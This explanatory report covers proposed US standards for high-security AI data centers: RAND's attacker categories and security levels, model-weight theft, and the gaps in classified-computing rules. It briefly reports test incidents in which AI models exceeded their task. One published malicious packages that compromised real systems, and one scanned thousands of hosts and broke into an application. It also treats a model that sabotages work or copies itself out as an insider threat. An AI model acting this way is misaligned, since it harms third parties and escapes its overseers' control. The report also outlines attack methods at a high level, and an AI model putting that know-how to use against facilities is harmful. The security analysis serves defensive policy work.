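# High-security data center standards for military and intelligence AI workloads

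## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asked for

A high-security AI data center is meant to protect its data, AI models and operation from the most capable state attackers. The United States has data centers for classified work and very large data centers for AI, but no settled public standard for a facility that must be both. The White House called for one on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of policy recommendations to federal agencies. The passage is on page 16, under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", and contains two sentences of reasoning and two recommended actions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in a public database of AI laws and policies, has the full wording.

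The 2025 AI Action Plan argues that AI systems are already well suited to processing raw intelligence, meaning intercepts, images and reports that analysts have not yet sifted, and that future systems could do vastly more. Agencies will therefore probably use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data. For this reason, the plan calls for any data center where such models are deployed to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

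The government has kept its most sensitive data on computers for decades under dedicated security rules, and this passage of the AI Action Plan does not explain why AI should need new ones. One possible reason is that an AI system serving a whole agency may read from many collections that officials used to keep apart, so one break-in could expose far more than before. Another is that the model itself is worth stealing. The plan discusses model theft elsewhere, but the argument here rests on the sensitivity of the data that goes into a model.

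### Models, training and use

A data center is a building full of networked computers, with the power and cooling to run them. In an AI data center, specialized chips do most of the computing, carrying out a model's arithmetic in parallel.

Those chips compute with the model's weights, the numbers set during training. RAND, a policy research organization, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The weights are stored as very large files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for any of the work that produced it.

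Frontier training produces a new model at the leading edge of capability. It starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text and other data, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then use large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning works on a smaller scale, training an existing model further on a limited set of data, such as an agency's own classified reports.

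Inference is the use of a finished model. The chips compute an answer from a request and the model's weights, without changing the weights. People in the field also call this deployment, which is why the word "deployed" in the passage matters.

An intruder could find more at a data center that trains models than at one that only runs them. A data center that only runs a model holds the weights and whatever users send to it. If an agency fine-tunes the model on classified reports, the new weights can retain traces of them, so the agency has to guard the model as closely as the reports. An intruder at a frontier training site could also reach the training data, unfinished versions of the model and the developer's methods.

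### What counts as the most sensitive data

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sorts US classified information into three levels by the harm its disclosure could do. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage.

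Some material carries restrictions beyond its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, is open only to people approved for that particular compartment, who may handle it only in accredited rooms or buildings. Raw intelligence often falls under such restrictions because an intercept can reveal how an agency got it.

The same scheme applies to computers. An agency authorizes a system to hold data up to a given level, and a system authorized for Secret data may not hold anything Top Secret. An analyst with a Top Secret report therefore cannot paste it into a company's public chatbot. The agency needs a copy of the model on hardware it has authorized for Top Secret data. The security of the data then depends partly on the security of the building, network and staff around that hardware.

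### The two recommendations

The first recommendation is to create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence community, the White House National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are to lead the work. They are to work with industry and, "as appropriate", with federally funded research and development centers. Universities, companies or nonprofits run these centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, mainly with government money.

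Unlike the other three agencies, NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and has no military or intelligence personnel to protect. It has long experience writing technical documents for others to use, and it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the AI Action Plan names as a participant. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing, CAISI tests the most advanced American and foreign models and is the industry's main government contact for AI testing. However, its assigned evaluations of AI capabilities and security risks are unclassified. The defense and intelligence agencies would therefore have to provide knowledge of secret systems and attackers, while NIST and CAISI could draft the technical documents and work with companies. That division of labor is sensible, but the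 White House did not specify it or put any of the four in charge of the others. For many other actions in the plan, it named a single lead, such as the Department of Homeland Security for a center to share information on AI threats.

A technical standard sets out the properties a product or facility must have, precisely enough for an inspector to check them. Guidance is advice on how to reach a goal, and its readers may adapt or ignore it. The two overlap in practice, and people loosely call many NIST publications standards even though they work as guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, is voluntary, as the House Science Committee notes. NIST has since published a draft on AI data center security, SP 800-239. Even a precise standard is binding only when a law, regulation, agency directive or contract requires compliance.

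A contract requirement is itself binding, so a company that signs and then falls short can lose the work or owe money. One of three executive orders that President Trump signed the day the AI Action Plan came out shows how a policy can become a contract term. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that the order told the White House budget office to issue guidance within 120 days on ideological neutrality in language models, and told agencies to write matching terms into their contracts. Under those terms, a vendor must pay to decommission its model if its noncompliance ends the contract. Nothing comparable accompanied the recommendation on data center standards.

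The second recommendation is to "advance agency adoption of classified compute environments" to support secure, large-scale AI work. A classified compute environment is a set of computers that an agency has authorized for classified data, whether the government or a cloud company owns them. Agencies already have such systems and can put more AI work on them under existing rules, without waiting for a new standard. If adoption runs well ahead of the standards, agencies will have put their most sensitive AI work in facilities that were not designed for the level of resistance the passage calls for.

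### What the passage leaves out

Although the heading begins with the word "Build", neither recommendation is to build anything. The passage gives no budget, deadline, sites or number of facilities, and it does not specify whether the government or private companies would own them. It defines "high-security" only by reference to the most capable state attackers, which leaves whoever writes the standards to decide what defenses are required. That may be reasonable in a document of this kind, but two agencies could both claim to follow the AI Action Plan while building to quite different levels of protection.

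Training goes unmentioned as well. The omission is easy to notice beside another of the same-day executive orders, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In that order a data center project is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Officials at the White House plainly knew how to name training when they wanted to include it. (The threshold also means that a secure facility with a smaller load would fall outside the order's definition, however much it mattered to national security.)

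This is only suggestive, because the order deals with permits and support for AI infrastructure in general, and its definition doesn't govern how to read a recommendation in a separate document. The ordinary meaning of "deployed" covers inference. Inference-only facilities are at least a coherent idea, since RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) contains a design for purpose-built sites that protect models after training. A standard for running models could still serve as a starting point for a standard on training them, though whether it should is disputed.

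### Two passages that are easy to confuse with it

The AI Action Plan also recommended, in its section on AI adoption within the Department of Defense, agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". In a major conflict, the department might need far more computing than it owns, and it wants its priority settled in advance. Such agreements would not make a commercial data center harder to break into, and even in a crisis the department could not lawfully load Top Secret data onto one unless someone had authorized the systems for that purpose.

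A third passage, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", is about theft. In it, the White House recommended that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with CAISI, work with leading American developers so that the companies themselves can protect their innovations from hackers, disloyal insiders and other threats.

The technical overlap is still large. A company guarding its model weights against a foreign intelligence service and an agency guarding classified data in a running model face some of the same attackers and need many of the same defenses. But the government has less authority over the company. An agency decides what may enter its classified systems, whereas a developer that trains a model with its own money on its own premises can decline the government's help. A standard for government data centers would apply to that developer only if it wanted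 government work or Congress passed a law requiring it.

### Legal standing

The AI Action Plan is not binding. It stems from an executive order of 23 January 2025, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which President Trump gave three advisers 180 days to submit an action plan on AI. The order did not require agencies to carry out the plan. Its three signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, describe its contents in the introduction as "policy recommendations". Latham & Watkins also concluded that neither agencies nor companies have to act on the plan, though the three executive orders issued the same day as the plan do bind agencies.

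White House recommendations can still prompt agencies to act because agency heads answer to the President, and Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy oversees the implementation. Little progress on the data center standards was visible at first. When a House subcommittee called Kratsios to testify in January 2026, the House Science Committee listed programs that had followed several of the recommendations, including up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories. It repeated the call for data center standards but named no steps toward them.

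A stronger directive followed on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on the defense and intelligence agencies' use of AI. It ordered his science adviser and budget director to develop, within 90 days, a roadmap for giving those agencies adequate access to advanced computing. The roadmap should provide for the "commissioning of advanced AI computing facilities" that meet "appropriate high security requirements", which is close to an instruction to build them.

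The memorandum's definitions section still does not define "high security". The facilities are to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", which again sounds like running models, although agencies may develop AI internally where a commercial product does not meet their needs. The facilities also depend on Congress appropriating the money. The Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, now have named roles in the roadmap, but NIST and CAISI do not.

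President Trump also ordered the agencies to submit, within 120 days, standardized methods for testing AI in national security, including ways to verify that high-security AI systems meet their requirements. Inspectors would need such methods to apply any standard effectively. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum's broad policies on adoption, security and accountability will become contract requirements for AI suppliers.

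The memorandum, like the AI Action Plan, lists help for private developers as a separate item. Agencies are to form partnerships with "willing" companies, and these partnerships may cover staff vetting, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and the physical and cyber security of data centers. One threat they target is distillation, which Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) explains as querying a model repeatedly to build an imitation of it. An attacker can do this through the model's public service without entering the data center, so stronger protection for the weights would not stop it.

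The 90-day deadline for the roadmap on secure facilities passed on 3 September 2026. No published version had been found by early December.

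## What it means to withstand a top state attacker

The White House did not define "the most determined and capable nation-state actors," but RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, had already described such an attacker fairly exactly. It also introduced the five-level scale with Security Level 5 (SL5) at the top. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, about how someone might steal a model's weights and what it would take to stop them. RAND's definitions are a natural choice for interpreting the passage in the AI Action Plan, although the passage does not refer to RAND's work.

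### Five kinds of attacker

RAND classifies operations rather than countries because one state can put very different amounts of effort into different targets. It defines five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, each with a matching security level.

| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
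| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

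The OC5 figures cover a single operation. RAND assumes the state also has infrastructure and access built up over decades, expertise years ahead of anything public, and powers no criminal group has, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications networks. The staff would include hackers, spies and people who break into buildings. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Even a rich state can afford to spend $1 billion on very few targets, and RAND expects only a handful of such operations. The same states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

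The AI Action Plan's two adjectives, "determined" and "capable", fit this division well. Capable states carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations, which differ mainly in how badly the state wants the target. If "determined" adds anything to "capable", it has to mean OC5, and the matching defense is SL5. A data center that handles much of the government's raw intelligence would plausibly attract an OC5 attack.

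### How an attacker could reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine groups, and attackers have used the vast majority of them on real systems. The experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. The table shows one method from each group, with the estimates for OC3 and OC5.

| Group | Example | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Drawing on a large stock of software flaws unknown to the makers | 20–40% | Over 80% |
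| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff into giving access | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting flaws in its code | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| AI-specific attacks | Extracting a model through its outputs | Up to 20% | 40–60% |
| Difficult access to data or networks | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 20–40% | 60–80% |
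| Physical access | Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment or services the organization uses | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Human intelligence | Placing a spy as a job candidate | Up to 20% | Over 80% |

The assumed victim is an average technology company with basic security, plus whatever particular defense the method has to overcome. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't steal them. The percentages therefore don't give the odds of a theft from a well-protected facility. They are more useful for identifying attacks that an ordinary company can leave out of its security plan but this kind of facility must cover. In the ratings, nine of the 38 methods have at most a 20 percent chance of success for OC3 attackers but a higher chance for a state (RAND's text counts eight). Among them are side-channel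 attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from the signals that equipment gives off or the time it takes to respond.

RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker has a better than 20 percent chance of succeeding with the attack it counters, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. An organization needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires a completely isolated network for stored weights, supervision of everyone who enters, and answers that always take the same time to compute, so that an observer learns nothing from the timing. Strong protection against one group of attacks does not make up for weakness against another, because an attacker can still bribe an engineer even if the software is flawless.

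### What SL5 does and does not promise

RAND defines each level from SL1 to SL4 as a system that can "likely thwart" the matching attacker. It defines SL5 more weakly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most cyber-capable institutions.

A facility that defeats most top-priority operations can still be breached if attackers keep trying. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of defeating each one. If it faces five over its lifetime, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. An agency that promised to "withstand" these attackers would have to specify an acceptable failure rate and the period it covers, and the AI Action Plan gives neither.

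The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Public evidence cannot settle this, because states, and often their victims, hide such operations.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It found that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take. One gap was a way to run a model for users while keeping its weights at SL5, which a data center for military and intelligence agencies has to do. These agencies have an advantage over a commercial service because their users can connect through closed classified networks instead of the public internet.

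RAND also intended the levels as rough benchmarks to help a security team judge whether its measures suit the attackers it fears, not as a standard. An organization could implement every measure listed for SL5 and still have a gap in its defenses.

### Three things to protect

The scale covers only theft of the weights. A government data center for AI also has to protect the secret data that people put into the model and keep the model running correctly and without interruption. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) builds on RAND's top level but extends its aims beyond confidentiality to integrity (freedom from tampering) and availability (running when people need it).

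A defense that protects one of these assets can leave another exposed. For example, a physical cap on how fast data can leave the building protects model weights much better than it protects short documents. RAND includes such a cap from SL4 upward, although its experts disagreed about how well it works. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and copying a single terabyte at one megabit per second would take about three months, which gives guards a fair chance to notice. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte intelligence report would be out in less than half a second.

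If an agency deletes every request and answer as soon as the user finishes, an intruder who arrives the next day will find little secret data, unless someone has fine-tuned the model on such data. But deletion doesn't protect the model's weights, which have to stay on the machines for the model to run.

Continuous operation often conflicts with secrecy. A second site keeps the service going if a missile or a power failure takes out the first, but it needs its own copy of the weights, and RAND advises keeping copies few and closely watched. RAND's SL5 benchmark also forbids connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault, so an outage could last longer. That might be acceptable to a company but not to a military command that relied on the model during a war.

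Keeping the model operating correctly requires separate defenses. An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, makes it much harder to get weights or reports out. But staff can still bring in documents that an adversary has written to mislead the model or, if the agency trains on them, to plant a hidden behavior in it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require screening of all outside data, though they concede that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. An intelligence agency can hardly avoid this danger because its job is to collect material from adversaries.

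### The evidence on weight theft

By December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen model weights from a frontier developer. But RAND counted one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking before mid-2024, involving Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak is known to have been a foreign intelligence operation, but both were irreversible because nobody can recall a file once it has spread across the internet.

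The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence of safety. Sophisticated intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who ran a stolen model on their own computers would also leave fewer signs than a criminal who had to sell or publish what they stole.

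Developers' defenses were probably well below the level needed to withstand this attacker. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the SL5 draft's first author, Lisa Thiergart, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She stressed that this was an informed guess, since nobody states it publicly. Her estimate covers companies, not classified government sites, but a model that an agency runs in a vault was usually developed by a company, and an attacker who only wants the weights will target whichever site is less secure.

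In a newer incident, unauthorized users got access to Mythos through a contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written summary from April. Mythos is a model from the AI company Anthropic that is very good at finding software flaws, and the company offers it only to vetted organizations. This was a serious failure of access control, but using a model through someone else's account is different from having its weights, because the company can cut off the account.

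### AI as the attacker's tool

The same model may also show how far AI helps attackers. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on AI and the economy that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Rudd was not there to confirm it. The four witnesses listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a trade association and three research institutes.

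SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carries a more modest account, which an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press on 23 June. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together on highly sensitive government systems. The official said it found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them as quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

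The public evidence supports the claim that the testers found vulnerabilities, but not that they used them to break in and steal data. The test was also an exercise, not a real intrusion. Shashank Joshi, the journalist whose article in *The Economist* spread Warner's remark, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take it literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". Nobody has published those conditions. Whether the testers started outside the networks or already had an account on them matters a great deal, because getting in is most of the work of attacking an isolated system. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing of new models before release, which gave him a reason to describe the result in the most alarming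 way.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also played down how unusual Mythos was, in a letter opposing a government order that restricted foreigners' access to the model. They wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". This weakens the case for restricting one model, but it also means that adversaries attacking a data center can get similar help from other models, including ones that anyone can download.

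Better-documented evidence came in July from tests that went wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, apparently treating its task as a simulation, published malicious software in Python's public package repository. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, where the code took credentials and reached other equipment. In another test, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's internet-facing application.

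These victims were ordinary organizations on the open internet, so the incidents prove little about classified networks. They do show that a model can carry out a supply-chain attack, one of RAND's nine groups, from start to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also cites security analyses by AI companies that describe state-associated groups using AI to assist their cyber operations.

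### Whether the 2024 attacker is still the right one

RAND made its estimates before all this and warned that some could change quickly. It marked seven of the 38 methods as especially likely to do so, including social engineering and the attacks specific to AI. It didn't mark either of the two entries on finding and stockpiling unknown software flaws, where Mythos has made the most obvious difference.

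RAND's description of the most capable attackers, OC5, is still fairly accurate. It already assumed that an OC5 operation had expertise years ahead of the public and a better than 80 percent chance of success using unknown flaws, so anyone designing against OC5 in 2024 was already planning for software with many vulnerabilities. AI also helps less with getting a spy hired, bribing a guard or picking up faint signals through a wall. If software defenses become less reliable, security will depend more on isolation and physical protection, and SL5 relies heavily on both.

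The lower categories have aged worse because RAND defines them by people, time and money, on the assumption that skilled labor is scarce. A group of ten with a good model may now be able to do what used to take a hundred specialists, in which case a facility built to SL3 or SL4 would stop fewer attackers than RAND expected. A state could also run more operations at OC5 strength than the handful RAND assumed. Agencies can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws first. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, has warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defense, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But an attacker needs only one open flaw, and an agency has to test and install every repair, often on old systems that it cannot easily switch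 off.

RAND's SL5 measures include protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. In the test, however, Mythos found vulnerabilities in systems that the official described as highly sensitive and secure. Meeting the existing rules for classified systems may therefore provide less protection than RAND's experts supposed.

RAND's 2024 list of attackers does not include the model inside the data center. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, which might sabotage work or copy itself out, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their March 2026 draft contains no measures specific to it. They otherwise keep RAND's top attacker unchanged, with 1,000 people and $1 billion. That is still a reasonable upper bound for human attackers, but a new standard should re-estimate what each category of attacker can do with current models instead of carrying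 over the 2024 ratings.

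## Existing security rules for classified computing and their gaps for AI

An agency that runs an AI model on classified data must already follow rules on the building, the computer system and, if it rents the computers, the cloud service. An agency official then decides whether the system may operate. The case for a new standard depends on how much of an AI data center these rules leave out and how much they cover in writing but not in practice.

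### The building

The strictest building rules apply to sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings accredited for the most closely held intelligence. The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705, 2010) sets uniform physical and technical requirements for all SCIFs.

The measurements are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). A standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on studs, with soundproofing between them. The wall also needs steel mesh or plywood if staff leave secret material outside safes and the site has no outer protection, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate. In that case guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes; otherwise they have 15.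 An accrediting official approves the design before construction and accredits the finished facility. The official may accept a different method if it protects at least as well.

The specification also covers TEMPEST, the protection against spying through the electromagnetic and other signals that equipment gives off. A certified specialist reviews the plans and decides whether the facility needs countermeasures, such as foil in the walls or breaks in metal pipes that could carry a signal outside. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, but the specification leaves the decision on shielding to the specialist.

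Many older facilities fall short of these rules. Fisher, a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence gave every SCIF in the United States until the end of 2028 to comply. He estimates that a compliant area costs several times as much as ordinary office space. That multiple would not apply to an AI data center, where the chips usually cost far more than the building. But these upgrades may leave fewer specialized builders available for new AI facilities.

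Accreditation under ICD 705 certifies a physical space. The software on the computers inside could still be full of holes.

### The computer system

Rules for the system itself start from NIST SP 800-53, the government's general catalog of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting data in transit or logging what administrators do. Because no system needs the whole catalog, NIST also publishes baselines, preselected sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

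Classified computers are national security systems, which have their own baselines in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) known as CNSSI 1253. The instruction overrides NIST's documents where they differ. An agency rates the harm that losing confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause for a system, each as low, moderate or high, and the three ratings determine the system's baseline.

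The baseline doesn't address classified information, so the agency has to add an overlay, a document that adapts the catalog to one kind of system or data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, includes the classified systems overlay in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*. Staff then tailor the resulting set of controls. They can remove a control that addresses no risk the system faces, or substitute another safeguard. They cannot remove a control on the grounds that they lack the means to implement it, and they must record any such shortfall as a risk. This restriction matters for AI because several ordinary controls are very hard to implement on an AI cluster.

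CNSS built the baselines around a typical system that is general-purpose, networked and shared by several users, and it concedes that few systems fit this description completely. It tells agencies to assume that insider threats exist and that skilled, persistent attackers may already be inside the network. CNSS therefore takes state attackers seriously, but it describes the baselines' protection against them as minimal.

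### Cloud services and the authorization to operate

If the agency rents computers from a cloud company, the service needs its own assessment. The General Services Administration's *Cloud Security* describes FedRAMP as the government-wide program for assessing, authorizing and monitoring cloud services, again at low, moderate or high impact. The Department of Defense has treated FedRAMP as the minimum for all its cloud services since December 2014, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

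The department adds its own scale of impact levels. The highest in DoD's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) is Impact Level 6 (IL6), which covers classified information up to Secret. According to the audit firm Schellman, a provider seeking IL6 needs the FedRAMP High baseline plus the CNSSI 1253 overlays. *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?*, a guide from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, puts the total at 430 controls. It gives the same number for IL5, which covers only unclassified data, so the number of controls is a poor measure of security.

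IL6 also excludes much of the data that the AI Action Plan covers. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), a companion guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), leaves missions above Secret to other department policies. The intelligence agencies manage computer system risks under the Intelligence Community's *ICD 503*, which encourages them to accept one another's accreditation decisions.

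Before a system goes into use, an authorizing official at the agency signs an authorization to operate. Under CNSSI 1253, the official approves the three ratings and the security plan, including every tailoring decision, and accepts the remaining risk for the agency. The official judges whether that risk is acceptable given what the agency needs the system for, so two officials with similar systems could reasonably decide differently. The authorization does not certify that the system would defeat a top-priority state operation. The sensitive government systems in which Mythos found vulnerabilities had presumably gone through a similar process.

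### NIST's rules for supercomputers

Of the systems that government security experts have long worked with, supercomputers are the most similar to AI data centers. Both link many processors to work on one job. NIST covers supercomputers in two documents on high-performance computing, written with specialists from the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Defense Department's supercomputing program.

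The earlier document, *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), is a conceptual guide that divides a supercomputer into four zones and contains no requirements. The login rules in the table come from the later document, which is an overlay.

| Zone | Purpose | Who can log in | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Connects users and outside networks to the system | All authorized users | Direct exposure to outside attacks |
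| Management | Configures the machines and schedules jobs | Administrators | Full privileges on one machine may extend to all |
| Computing | Runs the jobs | Administrators, and users while they have a job there | Data exchanges that bypass the operating system's protections |
| Data storage | Holds inputs and results | Administrators; users reach their files from other zones | Too much data to scan or back up in full |

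Ordinary security controls can badly slow the large computing systems used for AI. A large job runs on thousands of processors in step, so a security scan that delays one of them can leave the rest waiting. To save time, the machines in these systems also write directly into each other's memory, bypassing the operating system's core, where many security checks normally happen. A malware scanner that reads one gigabyte per second would need more than 11 days to scan one petabyte, and large systems hold many petabytes.

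*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of SP 800-234, adapts the catalog to these conditions. It adds a control on simultaneous sessions to the 287 in NIST's moderate baseline, and provides special guidance or discussion for 60 of the resulting 288. Many of the changes relax a control. Operators may log fewer events, delay software fixes until a long job ends, and skip regular scans of large file systems. Some never require users to log in again. These changes are sensible for a research machine, but most of them would help an attacker who can work for years.

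NIST announced the final version of the overlay on 4 May 2026, still with 60 tailored controls on the moderate baseline (*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, 2026). A system for the most sensitive intelligence would probably rate high for confidentiality at least, so its operators would have to add controls that the overlay does not tailor. NIST's guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve them. CNSS has approved SP 800-53, but CNSSI 1253 predates the overlay by almost four years and does not make it binding.

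### The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis

The supercomputing documents mention AI training but are not specifically about it. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that people had mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary ones, with no separate effort on cybersecurity requirements. The most direct study of these gaps is *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank.

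Researchers surveyed widely used security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and Cybersecurity Framework and the commercial standards ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. They looked for assumptions that fail for AI, such as those about how a system is laid out, where security controls can act and what defenders can see. Their test case was a data center that one organization owns and uses alone to train frontier models, and they did not assume a particular brand of chip.

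One analysis concludes that the most common standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain essential. It identifies gaps in internal network traffic, the management network, hardware and its supply chain, saved copies of the model, detection and response, and physical security. For now, it recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding an AI overlay. NIST published its draft SP 800-239 after this analysis.

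This research is useful, but its findings need adjusting for a classified site. For instance, it found that outside classified environments, data center standards rarely include enough protection against signal leakage. An agency building under ICD 705 already has TEMPEST review, so this gap mainly concerns commercial sites. The test case also differs from the AI Action Plan's subject, which is running models on government data, often for many groups of users. Weaknesses in chips and management networks affect both kinds of site, but model copies saved during training matter much less at a site that only runs finished models.

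### Accelerators and their firmware

AI chips (also called accelerators), network cards and switches all depend on firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. So do the small controllers that let an administrator remotely restart a server or install a new operating system, even when its main processor has stopped responding. An attacker who compromises firmware may keep access even after everything above it is reinstalled. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management network can spread across a whole cluster.

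SP 800-53 has controls on firmware integrity and on the supply chain, and the supercomputing overlay retains them. Under the overlay, operators should also clear a user's data from an accelerator before assigning it to the next user.

These controls are hard to apply well. An agency can check that firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature, but the signature doesn't protect against a flaw or back door that the manufacturer shipped. Few companies make the chips and network equipment, so a single buyer has little leverage to demand the source code or a factory inspection. Guo and colleagues add in SP 800-223 that some of the fast hardware may never have been thoroughly tested for security. A shared standard could help by getting many buyers to ask the same few suppliers for the same evidence.

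### Fast links between chips

A large model is usually spread over many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so most traffic in a training cluster moves between its own machines. Defenders of an ordinary data center concentrate on traffic entering and leaving the building, and put firewalls between parts of the internal network. A training cluster has too much internal traffic for inspection to be practical, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that the links between accelerators have no point where a security device could examine that traffic.

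SP 800-53 includes a control on protecting data in transit. In their 2025 draft overlay, Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting a supercomputer's internal traffic may not yet be practical, and suggest private networks that outsiders cannot reach. An agency could reasonably argue for doing the same on a classified system, since the cables never leave the guarded building. But isolation does little against an intruder who already controls one of the machines, and CNSS tells agencies to plan for that kind of intruder.

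A rule for encryption therefore exists, but it is hard to apply at this speed. Inspection is a gap, because the existing controls depend on an inspection point that the hardware doesn't provide. To close that gap, someone has to build monitoring into the chips or switches.

The problem is worse where users have different clearances. The think tank's test case has one tenant, whereas an intelligence agency might want analysts from many compartments to share a cluster. According to the overlay, a system with several tenants may need a separate overlay. Giving each compartment its own machines would be safer, but expensive chips would sit idle whenever that compartment had little work.

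### Model files small enough to carry away

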